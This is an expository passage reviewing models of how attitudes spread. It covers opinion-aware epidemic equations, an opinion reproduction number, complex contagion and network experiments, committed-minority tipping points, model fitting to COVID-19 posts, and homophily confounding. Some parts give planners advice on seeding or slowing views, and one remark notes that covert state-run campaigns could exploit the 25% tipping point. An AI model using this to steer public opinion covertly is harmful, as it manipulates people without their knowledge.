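Recent models put such a distribution into each compartment of a disease model. The infection in them is an actual disease, and the opinion is about protective behaviour such as wearing masks, from −1 (completely against) to 1 (completely in favour). Let f_S(w) and f_I(w) be the densities of susceptible and infected people with opinion w. For a disease that leaves no immunity, the common core is

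∂f_S/∂t = −f_S(w) ∫κ(w, v) f_I(v) dv + γf_I(w) + Q_S(w)

∂f_I/∂t = f_S(w) ∫κ(w, v) f_I(v) dv − γf_I(w) + Q_I(w)

These are the SIS equations written separately for each opinion. The integral adds up a susceptible person's risk from infected people of every opinion v, and κ (kappa) is the rate of transmission between people with opinions w and v. The γ terms represent recoveries. Q_S and Q_I represent changes of opinion through compromise and random influence, which move people along the scale without changing their health.

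Pinasco and colleagues make κ proportional to (1 − w)^α (1 − v)^α, where α sets how much opinions matter. With α at 1, two neutral people transmit the disease a quarter as easily as two people who reject all protection, and transmission is zero if either is fully in favour. Illness also changes opinions. Someone who catches the disease moves a fraction h of the way towards 1, and someone who meets an infected person without catching it moves the same fraction of the way towards −1. With h at 0.1, a person at 0.2 moves to 0.28 in the first case and 0.08 in the second. Recovery and the passage of time also push people towards −1, so only infection makes a person more careful, apart from random changes and conversation with someone more cautious. The effects of illness and time resemble contagion because they move a person towards one end of the scale whatever opinion the other person holds.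 Pinasco and colleagues prove that when conversation is the only influence and there are no random changes, everyone's opinion converges on the starting average.

In other versions, the news shifts people's opinions. *Impact of opinion formation phenomena in epidemic dynamics* (Albi, Calzola and colleagues, 2024) also includes each person's number of followers, so that influencers sway others more and are swayed less. A background message favours protection when infections exceed an alert level and opposes it when they fall below. In *Collective impact of opinion formation on agent-based epidemic dynamics* (Bondesan, Vecchio and colleagues, 2026), the message rises gradually from −1 (against precautions) when nobody is infected to 1 (in favour) when everyone is. Conversation in this model leaves the average opinion unchanged, so only the message can move it. The shape of the rise matters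 because a straight line would leave the message at −0.8, strongly against precautions, when 10% of people were infected. The paper estimates the shape from the first three months of COVID-19 in Italy and finds that perceived risk followed the burden of disease.

Feedback between illness and opinion can also keep both from settling. Bondesan, Borsotti and Fontana (2026), in *Kinetic Models of Opinion-Driven Epidemic Dynamics Modulated by Graphons*, place people on a social network and obtain repeated waves of infection with no outside trigger. Götz, Krüger and colleagues (2024), in *Chaos in Opinion-Driven Disease Dynamics*, combine bounded confidence with a rule that people abandon an opinion more readily when many of the infected share it. Their simulations produced regular cycles or chaotic swings, although the disease model and the opinion model each settle when run alone. A rise in support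 for precautions during an outbreak could therefore be part of a cycle that would have occurred without any campaign.

### The same fifty people under different rules

The outcome depends greatly on the rule. The table gives the approximate results of applying three rules to Hochreiter and Waldhauser's starting population, in which 45 people have attitudes between 0 and 0.35 and five have attitudes between 0.8 and 1. The results assume no treatment and no random influences.

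| Rule | Where the 50 people end |
|---|---|
| Spreaders raise others; nobody recovers | All above 0.75 |
| Everyone averages with everyone equally | All at 0.25 |
| People average only with views within 0.4 of their own | 45 at 0.18 and five at 0.90 |

Under contagion, the five spreaders pull the others up, but the 45 mild people do not pull them back down, because 0 on this scale means having no view rather than an opposing one. Five committed people can therefore move the whole population to an extreme. Under averaging, influence runs in both directions. A weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest opinions in it, so the population's opinions stay within their initial range.

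An intervention that works under one rule may be useless under another. Suppose a planner lowers one mild person's level by 0.1. Under contagion, with each contact adding 0.05, this delays that person's conversion by two contacts and changes nothing in the long run. Under equal averaging, it lowers the final level of all 50 people by 0.002. Cutting the five strong holders off from everyone else would stop the contagion completely, but under averaging it would only lower the final level of the other 45 from 0.25 to about 0.18.

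When people update their opinions by averaging them with other people's, conversation alone cannot move anyone outside the population's starting range of opinions, so a planner who wants to do so must add outside influence. Estrada, Glendinning and Nugent (2026) prove in their review, *Speaking of Opinions*, that influence tailored to each person can bring everyone to any chosen opinion if there is no limit on cost.

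With bounded confidence, the content of the message also matters. In the last row of the table, a message at 0.1 would have no effect on the five strong holders, because it is too far from their view. A steady message at 0.55 is within reach of both groups. If everyone heard it, it would slowly draw all 50 people to 0.55, more than double the starting average. If only the five heard it, they would move down for about fifteen rounds until they came within reach of the majority. If the message then stopped, the majority would absorb them at about 0.22.

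## When a view spreads widely: receptiveness, networks and repeated exposure

Under bounded confidence, a message too far from someone's own view has no effect on them. In *An "opinion reproduction number" for infodemics*, Brooks and Porter (2024) used this assumption to work out when a post spreads widely through a social network and when it dies out. In their model, a post expresses an opinion x0, on a scale from 0 to 1, that stays fixed as the post spreads. One person starts by showing it to all their contacts. Each contact whose opinion lies within a distance c of x0, which they call the receptiveness, passes it on in turn, and everyone else ignores it.

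### The opinion reproduction number

Let s be the share of people who are receptive. If opinions are spread evenly along the scale and x0 is not near either end, the receptive people are those between x0 − c and x0 + c, so s = 2c.

The opinion reproduction number, R, is the average number of new sharers that each sharer produces early on, when hardly anyone has seen the content. If a new sharer has on average m contacts besides the one who sent them the content, and each is receptive with probability s, then R = s × m.

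On a random network, where chance alone decides who knows whom, m equals the mean number of contacts, λ (lambda). Two effects cancel. The sender uses up one contact, but content is also more likely to reach people who have many contacts. The formula is then

R = sλ

Suppose people have five contacts on average, opinions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the content is at 0.5. If c is 0.2, everyone between 0.3 and 0.7 is receptive, so the receptive share s is 0.4 and R, which is five times s, is 2. If c is 0.05, s is 0.1 and R is 0.5. R is exactly 1 at the critical value, c = 0.1.

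Brooks and Porter checked this on simulated networks of 10,000 people, with five people sharing the content at the start. It spread widely when c was 0.2, but was shared only about 10 times in total when c was 0.05. The formula also gives 10, because the five starters produce an average of 2.5 new sharers, who produce 1.25 more, and so on, for a total of 10 including the starters.

### Why reach stops at the receptive share

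People who are not receptive never pass the content on, so it cannot reach more sharers than there are receptive people. How close it comes depends on R. Let y be the share of receptive people who eventually share the content. On a large random network, the final-size equation of the SIR model applies to the receptive people alone:

1 − y = e^(−Ry)

The table applies the equation to 2,000 people and content at 0.5. When R is 2, 79.7% of receptive people share the content, which is 31.9% of the whole population.

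| Mean contacts | Receptiveness (c) | R | Receptive people | People who share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 2 | 800 | 637 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 4 | 800 | 784 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 8 | 800 | 800 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 4 | 1,600 | 1,568 |

These figures assume that the content takes off. When R is 2 and one person starts it, the content dies out by chance about one time in five. In Brooks and Porter's simulations with 2,000 people and c at 0.2, the number of shares levelled off at about 800 as they gave people more contacts. The content reaches twice as many people in the fourth row of the table as in the second, although R is the same in both. An estimate of R from the first days of a post therefore gives little idea of how far it will spread.

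Long chains of shares are also a poor guide to how widely content spreads. In the same simulations, chains were longest when people had about four contacts each, well before the total number of people reached levelled off. With more contacts, the content reached nearly all receptive people in a few steps.

### Extreme content and outright adoption

Content near the end of the scale has a lower R because part of its range of receptive opinions falls outside the scale. With c at 0.2 and five contacts, content at 0.5 has an R of 2. At 0.1 the receptive opinions run only from 0 to 0.3, so R is 1.5, and at 0 it is exactly 1. For x0 close to 0, the critical receptiveness is 1/λ − x0, though Brooks and Porter print a plus sign instead of the minus.

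The penalty is much larger if most people are moderate. Brooks and Porter also tried a bell-shaped distribution of opinions with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. With c at 0.2 and five contacts, R is then about 4.8 for content at 0.5 but only 0.8 for content at 0.8. In this model, a campaign for an extreme position would do better to start with a milder version.

In this model, receptive people adopt the content's position outright instead of moving part of the way towards it. A large cascade may still leave the average attitude unchanged, because if opinions are spread evenly along the scale and the content is not near either end, as many receptive people move up as down. Full adoption is also a strong assumption, since people can share a post without agreeing with it.

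### When some people have far more contacts

On other networks m differs from the mean number of contacts. Brooks and Porter's general formula is

R = s × (mean of k² − mean of k) / (mean of k)

where k is a person's number of contacts. Squaring gives well-connected people extra weight. They are more likely to receive the content, because more links lead to them, and they then pass it to more people.

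Populations that all average five contacts can have different thresholds for spread. If everyone has exactly five, each sharer has four others to pass the content to, and it spreads when more than 25% of people are receptive. On the random network the threshold is 20%. If 90% of people have three contacts and 10% have 23, the mean is still five, but 46% of links lead to the well-connected tenth, m rises to 11.2 and the threshold falls to about 9%. Content with a c of 0.05, which died out on the random network, now has an R of 1.12.

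Content can cross the threshold this way and still reach few people. In that last case it would reach about 0.6% of the population, because most of the receptive people have three contacts, and usually none of those contacts is receptive.

Brooks and Porter also assume that people's opinions are unrelated to whom they know. If like-minded people tend to know each other, a sharer's contacts are more likely to be receptive than the average person. Content that appeals to 10% of people could then have an R of 2 if 40% of its sharers' contacts were receptive. It would spread quickly among receptive people but never beyond that 10% of the population.

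### Thresholds for joining in

In this model, one contact is enough for a receptive person to adopt the view, so the spread is a simple contagion. But for many decisions, people wait to see what others do. Granovetter modelled this in 1978 by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person joins in. In his best-known example, 100 people in a crowd have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The first person starts a riot alone, the second follows, and so on until all 100 riot. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the riot would stop at one person, though the two crowds are almost identical.

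In Watts's 2002 network version of the threshold model, people adopt a view when a certain fraction of their own contacts hold it. With a threshold of 25%, someone with four contacts adopts after one of them does, but someone with five needs two. A view that starts with a few people can spread widely only through people whom a single contact can convert. On a random network where everyone has a 25% threshold, each of these people who adopts converts an average of 1.27 others like them if people have three contacts on average, but only 0.62 if they have five. More contacts can therefore stop the spread, because a person with many contacts also has many who have not adopted, whereas in Brooks and Porter's model more contacts always raise R.

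### Long ties and wide bridges

Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, named the distinction between simple and complex contagion. Under their strict definition, one source is never enough for a complex contagion, however often it repeats the message. Centola and Macy give four reasons why people might wait for a second source:

- Some actions, such as strikes, pay off only if enough others take part.
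- A surprising story is more credible when it comes from several people.
- A new fashion or movement seems more legitimate once close friends have joined.
- Excitement builds in gatherings.

Granovetter argued in 1973 that weak ties spread things further than close friendships do, because acquaintances often link distant parts of a network, while close friends mostly know the same people. Watts and Strogatz later showed that a few such long ties can bring everyone in a clustered network within a few steps of everyone else. Centola and Macy accepted that weak ties spread diseases and job news further, but disputed this for behaviour that people adopt only after confirmation from several contacts.

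When people adopt a view only after several of their contacts hold it, links to distant people can hinder its spread. Suppose 1,000 people form a ring, each knows the two nearest people on either side, and everyone adopts a view once two contacts hold it. If persons 1 and 2 start, person 3 knows both and adopts, then person 4, who knows 2 and 3, and so on round the ring. If person 3's link to person 1 is replaced with a link to person 500, person 3 has only one contact who has adopted, so the spread stops in that direction. Person 500 does not adopt through the new link either, because one contact is not enough. If one contact were enough, the same link would start a second outbreak on the far side of the ring.

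A complex contagion therefore needs a wide bridge, meaning several links between two groups that let people on the far side hear from more than one adopter. Centola and Macy suggest that this partly explains why social movements often spread between neighbouring places, which tend to share many ties.

### The 2010 network experiment

Centola (2010), in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, tested the idea on 1,528 people recruited from health websites. He gave each person six or eight anonymous "health buddies" and assigned people at random to one of two kinds of network. In the clustered kind, a person's buddies were often each other's buddies. In the random kind, he rewired the links so that they rarely were, but kept each person's number of buddies the same. One starting account in each network invited its buddies to register for a health forum that nobody outside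 the study could see. Whenever someone registered, their buddies received an email. The experiment used six matched pairs of networks, with 98 to 144 people in each network, and each run lasted three weeks.

On average, 53.8% of people in the clustered networks registered, compared with 38.3% in the random ones, and registration spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks. People were significantly more likely to register after two emails than after one, and a third email added a smaller increase. Fewer than 15% of those who registered after one email returned to the forum, compared with more than 30% after two and 40% after three.

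Centola assigned people to the two kinds of network at random, so differences between the people are unlikely to explain the result. The return visits are weaker evidence, since he did not randomise how many emails each person got. Registering for a free forum also takes little effort and is weak evidence about attitudes. Centola expected more demanding behaviour, such as dieting or vaccination, to depend on clustering even more.

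Reinforcement made registration more likely in the experiment but was not necessary for it. Each network had a single starting account, so the first people to register must have done so after one email. If everyone's threshold had been two emails, registration would not have spread.

### When reinforcement helps but is not required

Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024) model this difference in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*. At each exposure to an adopter, a person adopts with probability p1 until they have met a set number of different adopters, and with a higher probability, p2, from then on. The strict threshold model is the special case where p1 is 0 and p2 is 1.

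The trade-off already appears with two adopters, who can approach the same person or two different people. Suppose the higher probability applies from the second adopter onwards.

| p1 | p2 | Expected converts, same person | Expected converts, two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.60 |

Approaching the same person is far better in the first row but barely better in the second, where it also leaves a circle of acquaintances unreached. That is a greater disadvantage at every later step.

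Wan and colleagues simulated the full process on clustered and random networks across all combinations with p2 at least as large as p1. Even under the conditions most favourable to clustering, content reached at least 5% more of the population on clustered networks than on random ones in only 22% of the combinations. This happened only when p2 was at least about 1.9 times p1, and studies of real peer influence rarely find a ratio above two. In most cases the content spread at least as far on the random networks, and when it reached nearly everyone on both, it spread faster on the random ones.

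A threshold like the one for R explains much of this. On a random network where everyone has k contacts and adopters stay influential for one step, a behaviour spreads without reinforcement once p1 is above 1/(k − 1). With six contacts, that is 20%. If adopters stay influential for five steps, the threshold falls to about 4.4%, and probably few views that spread at all convert a smaller share of people than that.

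Wan and colleagues consider Centola's 2010 result genuine but untypical, because his participants had few buddies and the period of influence was probably short, and both conditions favour clustered networks. Their own networks are artificial, and in most runs everyone is equally easy to persuade. They have shown that Centola's result need not generalise, but not how often it does.

### Committed minorities

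Centola, Becker and colleagues looked for a tipping point in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018). They put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round the software paired people at random, showed both the same face and asked them to name it. Players earned money if their names matched and lost money if they did not, so each group soon settled on one name. The experimenters then added people instructed to push a different name and never give way.

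When these committed people made up less than 25% of the group, on average only 6% of the others were using the new name at the end. At 25% to 27%, between 72% and 100% were using it, and at 31% everyone did. In one pair of groups, a single extra committed person made the difference between failure and success.

In the study's model, the result follows from players choosing the name that would have paid best in about their last 12 meetings. If 15% of partners use the new name, the chance that a player met it in most of those meetings is about 0.07%. If 25% do, the chance is about 1.4%, roughly 20 times as high. Each player who switches raises the chance that others will, and the committed people never switch back. The model's tipping point for large populations is 24.3%.

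Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal figure. It comes from a setting in which the players did not care which name won and were paid to agree. People who are attached to a view might hold out for longer, although in the model a bias towards the old name raised the tipping point only slightly. The experiment also measured which names people used, not their attitudes. Centola and colleagues suggest that covert campaigns could use the finding, citing research on the 50 Cent Party, people whom the Chinese government pays to steer discussion on social media. Reaching 25% of the active accounts in one forum may not take many people, though reaching 25% of a large population would.

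### Telling the two kinds of spread apart

Data from outside the laboratory can make simple contagion look complex. In *Emergent contagion complexity*, Tang, Kaiser and colleagues (2026) simulated two communities in which each exposure acts independently. Each converted contact has a 1% chance of converting a person in one community and a 4% chance in the other. With two converted contacts, a person's chance of conversion is 2% in the first community and 8% in the second. With ten, it is 10% and 34%.

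Suppose an analyst pools the data without knowing there are two communities. The idea spreads more in the second community, so people with many converted contacts mostly live there. If 90% of the people with two converted contacts come from the first community and 90% of those with ten come from the second, the pooled chances of conversion are 2.6% and 31%. People with five times as many converted contacts are about twelve times as likely to convert, which looks like strong reinforcement although there is none.

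Hébert-Dufresne, Allard and colleagues (2026), in *Simpson's paradox explains the ubiquity of nonlinear, threshold, and complex contagions*, prove a stronger version, that pooled data can show a sharp threshold even if each extra contact has less effect than the one before in every group. They recommend experiments within groups where possible.

Tang and colleagues offer a statistical test that fits the data with one shared rule, then with a mixture of several, and checks which better predicts the behaviour of people left out of the fit. On simulated data, the test correctly identified a single complex rule when there was one, and two simple rules when there were two. They have not yet applied it to a real contagion.

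Randomised experiments avoid the problem, and some find reinforcement. *Direct and Indirect Influence on Likes in Social Media* (2026) describes a countrywide field experiment in which people exposed to several active peers adopted more often than they would if each exposure acted independently. An upward-bending curve in observational data is still weak evidence of reinforcement.

### Where to intervene

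For simple contagion, a planner who wants a view to spread should start with well-connected people scattered across the network, and one who wants to slow it should cut the few long ties between communities. If people need to hear the view from two sources, the planner should instead start with people who share contacts. Cutting a single long tie then has no effect, because the view could not spread through that tie alone. Narrowing a wide bridge between communities until nobody on the far side has two contacts across it stops the view from crossing. Centola therefore advised health campaigns to work through clustered residential networks rather than the casual contacts that spread disease.

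That advice is safe only if people very rarely adopt after a single contact. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) argues that long ties speed up the spread when people sometimes adopt below their threshold. Even when reinforcement is strong, clustering the first adopters is not always best. In *When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades* (2026), a simulation of firms taking up digital technology, adoption took off in 16% of runs when the first adopters were all in one community, 47% when they were placed at random, and 86% to 88% when they were the best-connected firms or those linking communities.

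*Emergent Directedness in Social Contagion* (2025) reports that standard measures of who is central in a network are also a poor guide to complex contagion, because the routes it can take depend on how people's thresholds vary. To choose where to start a campaign, a planner therefore needs to know both who knows whom and how often one contact is enough to persuade someone. A small randomised trial could measure the latter before the campaign begins.

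## How well the models match data on real ideas and attitudes

Most of the results so far come from simulations, proofs and small experiments. In *The power of a good idea*, Bettencourt and colleagues complained that few researchers had applied such models directly to data. They did so for the spread of Feynman diagrams, the drawings physicists use to organise long calculations about particles. David Kaiser, a member of the team, had already reconstructed who learned the diagrams from whom, so they could compare the fitted curves with that record.

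### Feynman diagrams among physicists

Bettencourt and colleagues went page by page through the main physics journal in each of the USA, Japan and the USSR and counted the authors who used or discussed Feynman diagrams. The counts run from 1949 to 1954 for the USA and Japan, and from 1952 to 1959 for the USSR, where Cold War isolation delayed their adoption. Citations would have been a poor guide, because early authors often cited Feynman or Dyson, who introduced the method, without using the diagrams, and later authors used the diagrams without citing either.

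They compared three models, all of which let newcomers such as graduate students join the population and let people leave it:

- The SIR model turns people into adopters as soon as they take up the idea.
- The SEI model drops recovery and adds a period of incubation (E, for exposed) between meeting the idea and publishing with it.
- The SEIZ model also adds sceptics (Z), who recruit people to their own side, and lets repeated contact with adopters shorten the incubation.

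The table gives the best-fitting R0 in each case, with the average time for which an adopter stays active in brackets.

| Model | USA | Japan | USSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIR | 12 (22 years) | 50 (25 years) | 6 (5 years) |
| SEI | 38 (40 years) | 150 (26 years) | 53 (15 years) |
| SEIZ | 18 (40 years) | 75 (32 years) | 19 (13 years) |

The values of R0 are high because adopters stay active for a long time. In the SIR fit for the USA, an adopter won over only about one physicist every two years but stayed active for 22 years.

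Six years of data cannot show whether people use a technique for 20 years or 40. Bettencourt and colleagues capped the period of use at 40 years, and the best fits of the SEI and SEIZ models to the American data gave exactly that value. Lowering the cap to 20 years, with the other estimates unchanged, would reduce the American R0 in the SEI model from 38 to about 17.

The SEIZ model fits the American data best, with an average error of 1.5 authors per data point against 2.8 for the SIR model. For the USSR it does no better than the SEI model. Japan has the highest R0 in all three models, which is consistent with the history, since Japanese physicists had founded a theory group with its own newsletter and new universities were spreading young researchers around the country. Whether the USA or the USSR has the higher R0 depends on the model.

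Bettencourt and colleagues conclude that Feynman diagrams spread like a very slow disease, but list several ways ideas differ from diseases. The immune system doesn't clear ideas, and a physicist who leaves a field can take up its methods again years later. People also deliberately prolong an idea's infectious period by writing it down. In the equations, a rival idea acts like a vaccine, because people who adopt it are no longer susceptible to the first.

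Physicists usually learned to use Feynman diagrams from other physicists. Over 80% of the early adopters were students or postdoctoral researchers, and Bettencourt and colleagues know of only one case in which a few physicists learned from articles or textbooks alone. People can come to dislike a policy without being taught, so the study is better evidence about how techniques spread than about how attitudes do.

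### Posts about COVID-19

Cinelli, Quattrociocchi and colleagues (2020), in *The COVID-19 social media infodemic*, estimated R0 on five platforms from the activity of 3.7 million users between 1 January and 14 February 2020. They counted a user as infected once that user had posted about COVID-19, so R0 is the average number of other users each infected user prompts to start posting about it. They fitted the SIR model and a growth formula that reproduces the shape of a curve without assuming a particular mechanism. The ranges in the table run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of their estimates.

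| Platform | R0, growth formula | R0, SIR model |
|---|---|---|
| Gab | 1.42–1.52 | 2.2–2.5 |
| Reddit | 1.44–1.51 | 2.4–2.8 |
| YouTube | 1.56–1.70 | 3.2–3.5 |
| Twitter | 1.65–2.06 | 4.0–5.1 |
| Instagram | 2.02–2.64 | 110–160 |

The two models' R0 ranges do not overlap on any platform, so the estimate depends more on the choice of model than on the uncertainty within each one. The ranking is more reliable, since both models put Instagram first, then Twitter and YouTube, with Reddit and Gab close together at the bottom. Cinelli and colleagues call the SIR estimate for Instagram unrealistic. The number of people posting there jumped abruptly, and a smooth epidemic curve can match a jump only with a very large R0.

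### One rising curve, many explanations

The models disagree because a rising curve contains less information than it seems to. Early in an SIR epidemic, when almost everyone is susceptible, infections grow at the rate γ(R0 − 1). If g is the growth rate in the data, then

R0 = 1 + g/γ

Suppose the number of people posting about a subject grows exponentially at a rate of 0.2 per day. If each person influences others for two days, γ is 0.5 and R0 is 1.4. If the influence lasts ten days, R0 is 3, and if it lasts a hundred days, R0 is 21. All three produce the same early curve, so early counts of new posters cannot be used to tell which is right.

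The curve would also look the same if nobody influenced anybody and people posted in response to a growing stream of news, in which case R0 would be 0. Posting about COVID-19 did change pace on all five platforms around 20 January 2020, the day of the World Health Organization's first situation report.

Loru, Delmastro and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling infodemics on a global scale*, looked for outside causes of online content about COVID-19 in 30 countries, using data from the end of 2020 onwards. A 1% rise in a country's COVID-19 deaths was associated with a 0.16% rise in content, and a 1% rise in deaths elsewhere in the same world region with a 0.26% rise. Deaths at home and in the region, together with the season and the day of the week, accounted for about half of the variation in content. The link with deaths at home had faded to almost nothing by the end of 2021. These associations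 don't prove that deaths caused the posts, and people may also have influenced each other, but an epidemic model fitted to the same posts would attribute any effect of the deaths to contagion.

Researchers also need separate evidence for what a fitted parameter means. *Spreading dynamics of information on online social networks* (2025) presents one equation that closely fits the spread of messages that reached many users on the Chinese platforms WeChat and Weibo. Its parameter γ (not the recovery rate here) is 0.24 for WeChat, which the paper interprets as the share of friends that two connected users have in common. The paper acknowledges that the fit alone does not support this interpretation.

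### Describing a past curve and forecasting a new one

According to the review *Opinion dynamics* (2025), calibration uses data to estimate plausible values for a model's parameters, and validation uses data to test the model's predictions. Many published fits involve only calibration.

*Integrating Persuasion Theory into the Epidemiological Modelling of Health Misinformation Spread* (Sikosana, Maudsley-Barton and Ajao, 2026) fitted a six-compartment model to about 360,000 tweets from a collection of COVID-19 misinformation. Three compartments describe the disease and three the misinformation. No term connects the two halves, so the misinformation half is an ordinary SIR model under new names. Its fitted rates of 0.204 and 0.139 a day give an R0 of 1.47. With that R0, the SIR formulas give a peak of 6% and leave 44% of people untouched, the same figures the paper reports.

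They next let the spreading rate vary with the tone of the posts, their length, and the likes and retweets they received. This cut the typical error by 5.5% and moved the model's peak from day 150 to day 160. The tweets cover March to July 2020, at most 153 days, so if day 1 is the start of the data, the new peak falls after the data end.

To test whether the model generalises, Sikosana and colleagues fitted it to two other collections of data, but they re-estimated the parameters each time. This shows that the equations can fit several curves, but not that parameters from one outbreak can predict another. The researchers describe their aim as "explanatory fit" and warn that many combinations of parameters give similar curves.

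Some matches are weaker still. In *Sentiment amplification and optimal control of an enhanced SEIR-based model*, Li and Hu (2025) based a hypothetical incident on a real scandal over high lead levels in children at a Chinese kindergarten, and assumed many of the parameters. They programmed outside shocks for days 15 and 30, and took the resulting double wave as support for their settings. Online attention in the real case rose from under 100 posts to its peak in about a week, whereas the simulated peak came after about 32 days.

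A proper test estimates the parameters from one period, keeps them fixed and predicts a later period. *Testing the validity of multiple opinion dynamics models* (2026) reports such a test on several topics from the European Social Survey, a repeated survey of attitudes. It covers opinion-dynamics models, the family that includes averaging and bounded confidence, but not epidemic equations. The models did well on simulated data but failed to predict future years of the survey. Most of them "froze" during calibration, meaning that they predicted no change from one year to the next. In effect, the parameters that fit best were those under which people did not influence each other.

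This is strong evidence against using these models to forecast national attitudes, though it may be less relevant to fast-moving online topics. Surveys also don't record who talks to whom. Results can be better when researchers have data on individual users. *Voter model can accurately predict individual opinions in online populations* (2025) reports success with a model in which people copy the opinions of those they are connected to. But inferring one user's opinion from their connections' opinions is easier than forecasting how everyone's opinions will change, and it could succeed even if connected people had agreed from the start rather than copying each other.

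The Feynman data have the same limitation. The SEIZ model fitted them about equally well whether adopters or sceptics had the higher R0, so the first six years of data were not enough to tell which side would eventually win. Bettencourt and colleagues accepted only solutions in which the adopters had the higher R0, because they already knew that the adopters had won.

### Friends who were already alike

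Similar people tend to become friends, which sociologists call homophily. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) illustrates why contagion is hard to identify in observational data with a question that parents ask: if your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? If Ian jumps after his friend Joey, Joey may have inspired him. Or they may have become friends because they both love roller coasters, which goes with a taste for jumping off bridges. Or they may both be on a bridge that is falling down. Restraining Joey helps to keep Ian from jumping only if there is some contagion between them.

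Similarity between friends can look like influence. In an invented example, half of a population distrusts officials and half trusts them. Over a year, 40% of the distrustful and 10% of the trusting turn against a vaccine, without influencing one another. Four in five friendships are between people of the same type. Among people whose friend turns against the vaccine, 30% also do, compared with 23% of those whose friend does not. An analyst who did not know which type each person was might conclude that a friend's change of mind raises a person's own chance of turning against the vaccine by almost a third.

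Shalizi and Thomas prove that observational data generally cannot separate influence between friends from the tendency of similar people to become friends. If Ian and Joey are friends, Joey's past behaviour is a clue to his own hidden traits and, because friends resemble each other, to Ian's. Ian's traits affect what he does next, so his behaviour will be related to Joey's earlier behaviour even if neither influences the other. Following both for longer does not solve this, and neither does allowing for Ian's own earlier behaviour.

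One way to separate contagion from the similarity of friends is to measure every trait that affects either the behaviour or the choice of friends, but this is difficult. Shalizi and Thomas discuss a careful study that matched users of an instant-messaging service on 46 characteristics, and point out that unmeasured traits could still explain part of the apparent contagion. Shared circumstances can also be mistaken for contagion. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) describes two students, Pat and Lee, who become friends because both have recently been injured, and whose weight then changes because of their injuries.

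In a 2007 study of obesity, Christakis and Fowler proposed a test to separate influence from shared background. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey does not name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian, whereas a shared background should affect both alike. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network with no influence at all and still found the one-sided pattern. It can arise when people named as friends differ systematically from the people who name them. Their argument shows that this kind of data cannot rule out the bias, but not that the bias is large in any particular study.

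### Shares without attitudes

Cinelli and colleagues counted everyone who posted about COVID-19 as infected, whatever the post said. The posts' subjects ranged from prayers and racism to the suspension of flights. A user who called the virus harmless and a doctor who corrected that user would each add one case to the same curve.

The routes that shares take are partly hidden in the data. *How did Ebola information spread on twitter* distinguishes a broadcast, in which most people share straight from the source, from viral spread along chains. It uses two measures, the percentage of retweets made directly from the original tweet and the number of generations in the longest chain. In its example, a tweet receives eight retweets, four of them direct, and the longest chain has three generations. But *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024)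 points out that many platforms credit every reshare to the original poster. The raw record of that tweet would therefore look like a pure broadcast, with eight direct retweets and a chain of one generation. Researchers can try to reconstruct the chains, but the risk of error grows with the size of the cascade (all the shares that stem from one post).

*Characterizing Information Propagation in Social Media with Branching Processes* reports that most cascades die out early and a few grow very large, so comparisons between kinds of content can easily mistake differences in size for differences in shape. To avoid this, Juul and Ugander compared cascades of the same size in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021). The previously reported differences in shape between true and false news on Twitter almost disappeared. They conclude that the two probably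 spread by similar mechanisms and differ mainly in basic infectiousness. Differences between videos, images, news and petitions remained even among cascades of the same size.

Differences in infectiousness alone can produce differences in the shape of cascades. Suppose the number of further sharers each sharer produces follows a Poisson distribution with mean R. A cascade of three people is either a chain, with probability R²e^(−3R), or one person with two direct followers, with half that probability. Two thirds of three-person cascades are therefore chains, whatever R is. A higher R makes large cascades more common, and large cascades tend to be deeper. An analyst who pooled cascades of all sizes would therefore find that more infectious content travels in longer chains, and might look for a special mechanism to explain it.

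Software that tried to detect false news from the shape of its cascades would therefore mostly detect large cascades. Cinelli and colleagues similarly found that, on each platform, the total number of posts linking to questionable sources grew in proportion to the number linking to reliable ones, although on Gab the questionable posts drew four times as many reactions each.

### Whether a changed person changes others

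Researchers can avoid the problem of homophily by randomly assigning a treatment to one person and observing its effect on another. Nickerson (2008), in *Is Voting Contagious?*, did this in two canvassing experiments with households of two registered voters. The person who opened the door heard either an appeal to vote or, as a placebo, a pitch for recycling. Nickerson then compared turnout among the other voters in the two groups of households. Someone had opened the door in every household, so the groups differed only in the message.

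In both experiments, 60% of the propensity to vote passed to the other person. If the appeal raised turnout by 10 percentage points among those who heard it, it raised turnout by 6 points among those who did not. The appeal itself may have been passed on, since one person could have told the other about the canvasser.

That is less likely with a text message, which other people rarely see. Bhatti, Dahlgaard and colleagues texted young Danish voters in two nationwide experiments, reported in *How Voter Mobilization from Short Text Messages Travels within Households and Families* (2017). About 30% of the effect spilled over to others in the household, even to parents, though the researchers describe the effects as subtle.

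These experiments are much better evidence of transmission than any fitted curve, but they concern turnout rather than attitudes. Someone may vote because their partner is voting, without changing any of their opinions. The same design would work for attitudes if researchers canvassed one partner about an issue and then surveyed the other.

Whether a campaign resembles an epidemic depends on R, the average number of further people whom each changed person changes. If R is below 1 and stays the same at every step, a campaign that directly changes 10,000 people changes 10,000/(1 − R) in total. The total is 10,000 if R is 0, which makes the campaign a broadcast, about 14,300 if R is 0.3, and 25,000 if R is 0.6. Nickerson's result supports only the first step, which would bring the total to 16,000, because he did not measure whether the second voter influenced anyone outside the home.

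If a planner in a city of a million people estimates an R0 of 2 from the growth in posts on a subject, the SIR model predicts that a campaign starting with 10,000 people will change the attitudes of about 800,000. If the R0 for attitudes is actually 0.3, the campaign will change about 14,300 people's attitudes.

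## How an algorithm searches for a mix of treatments

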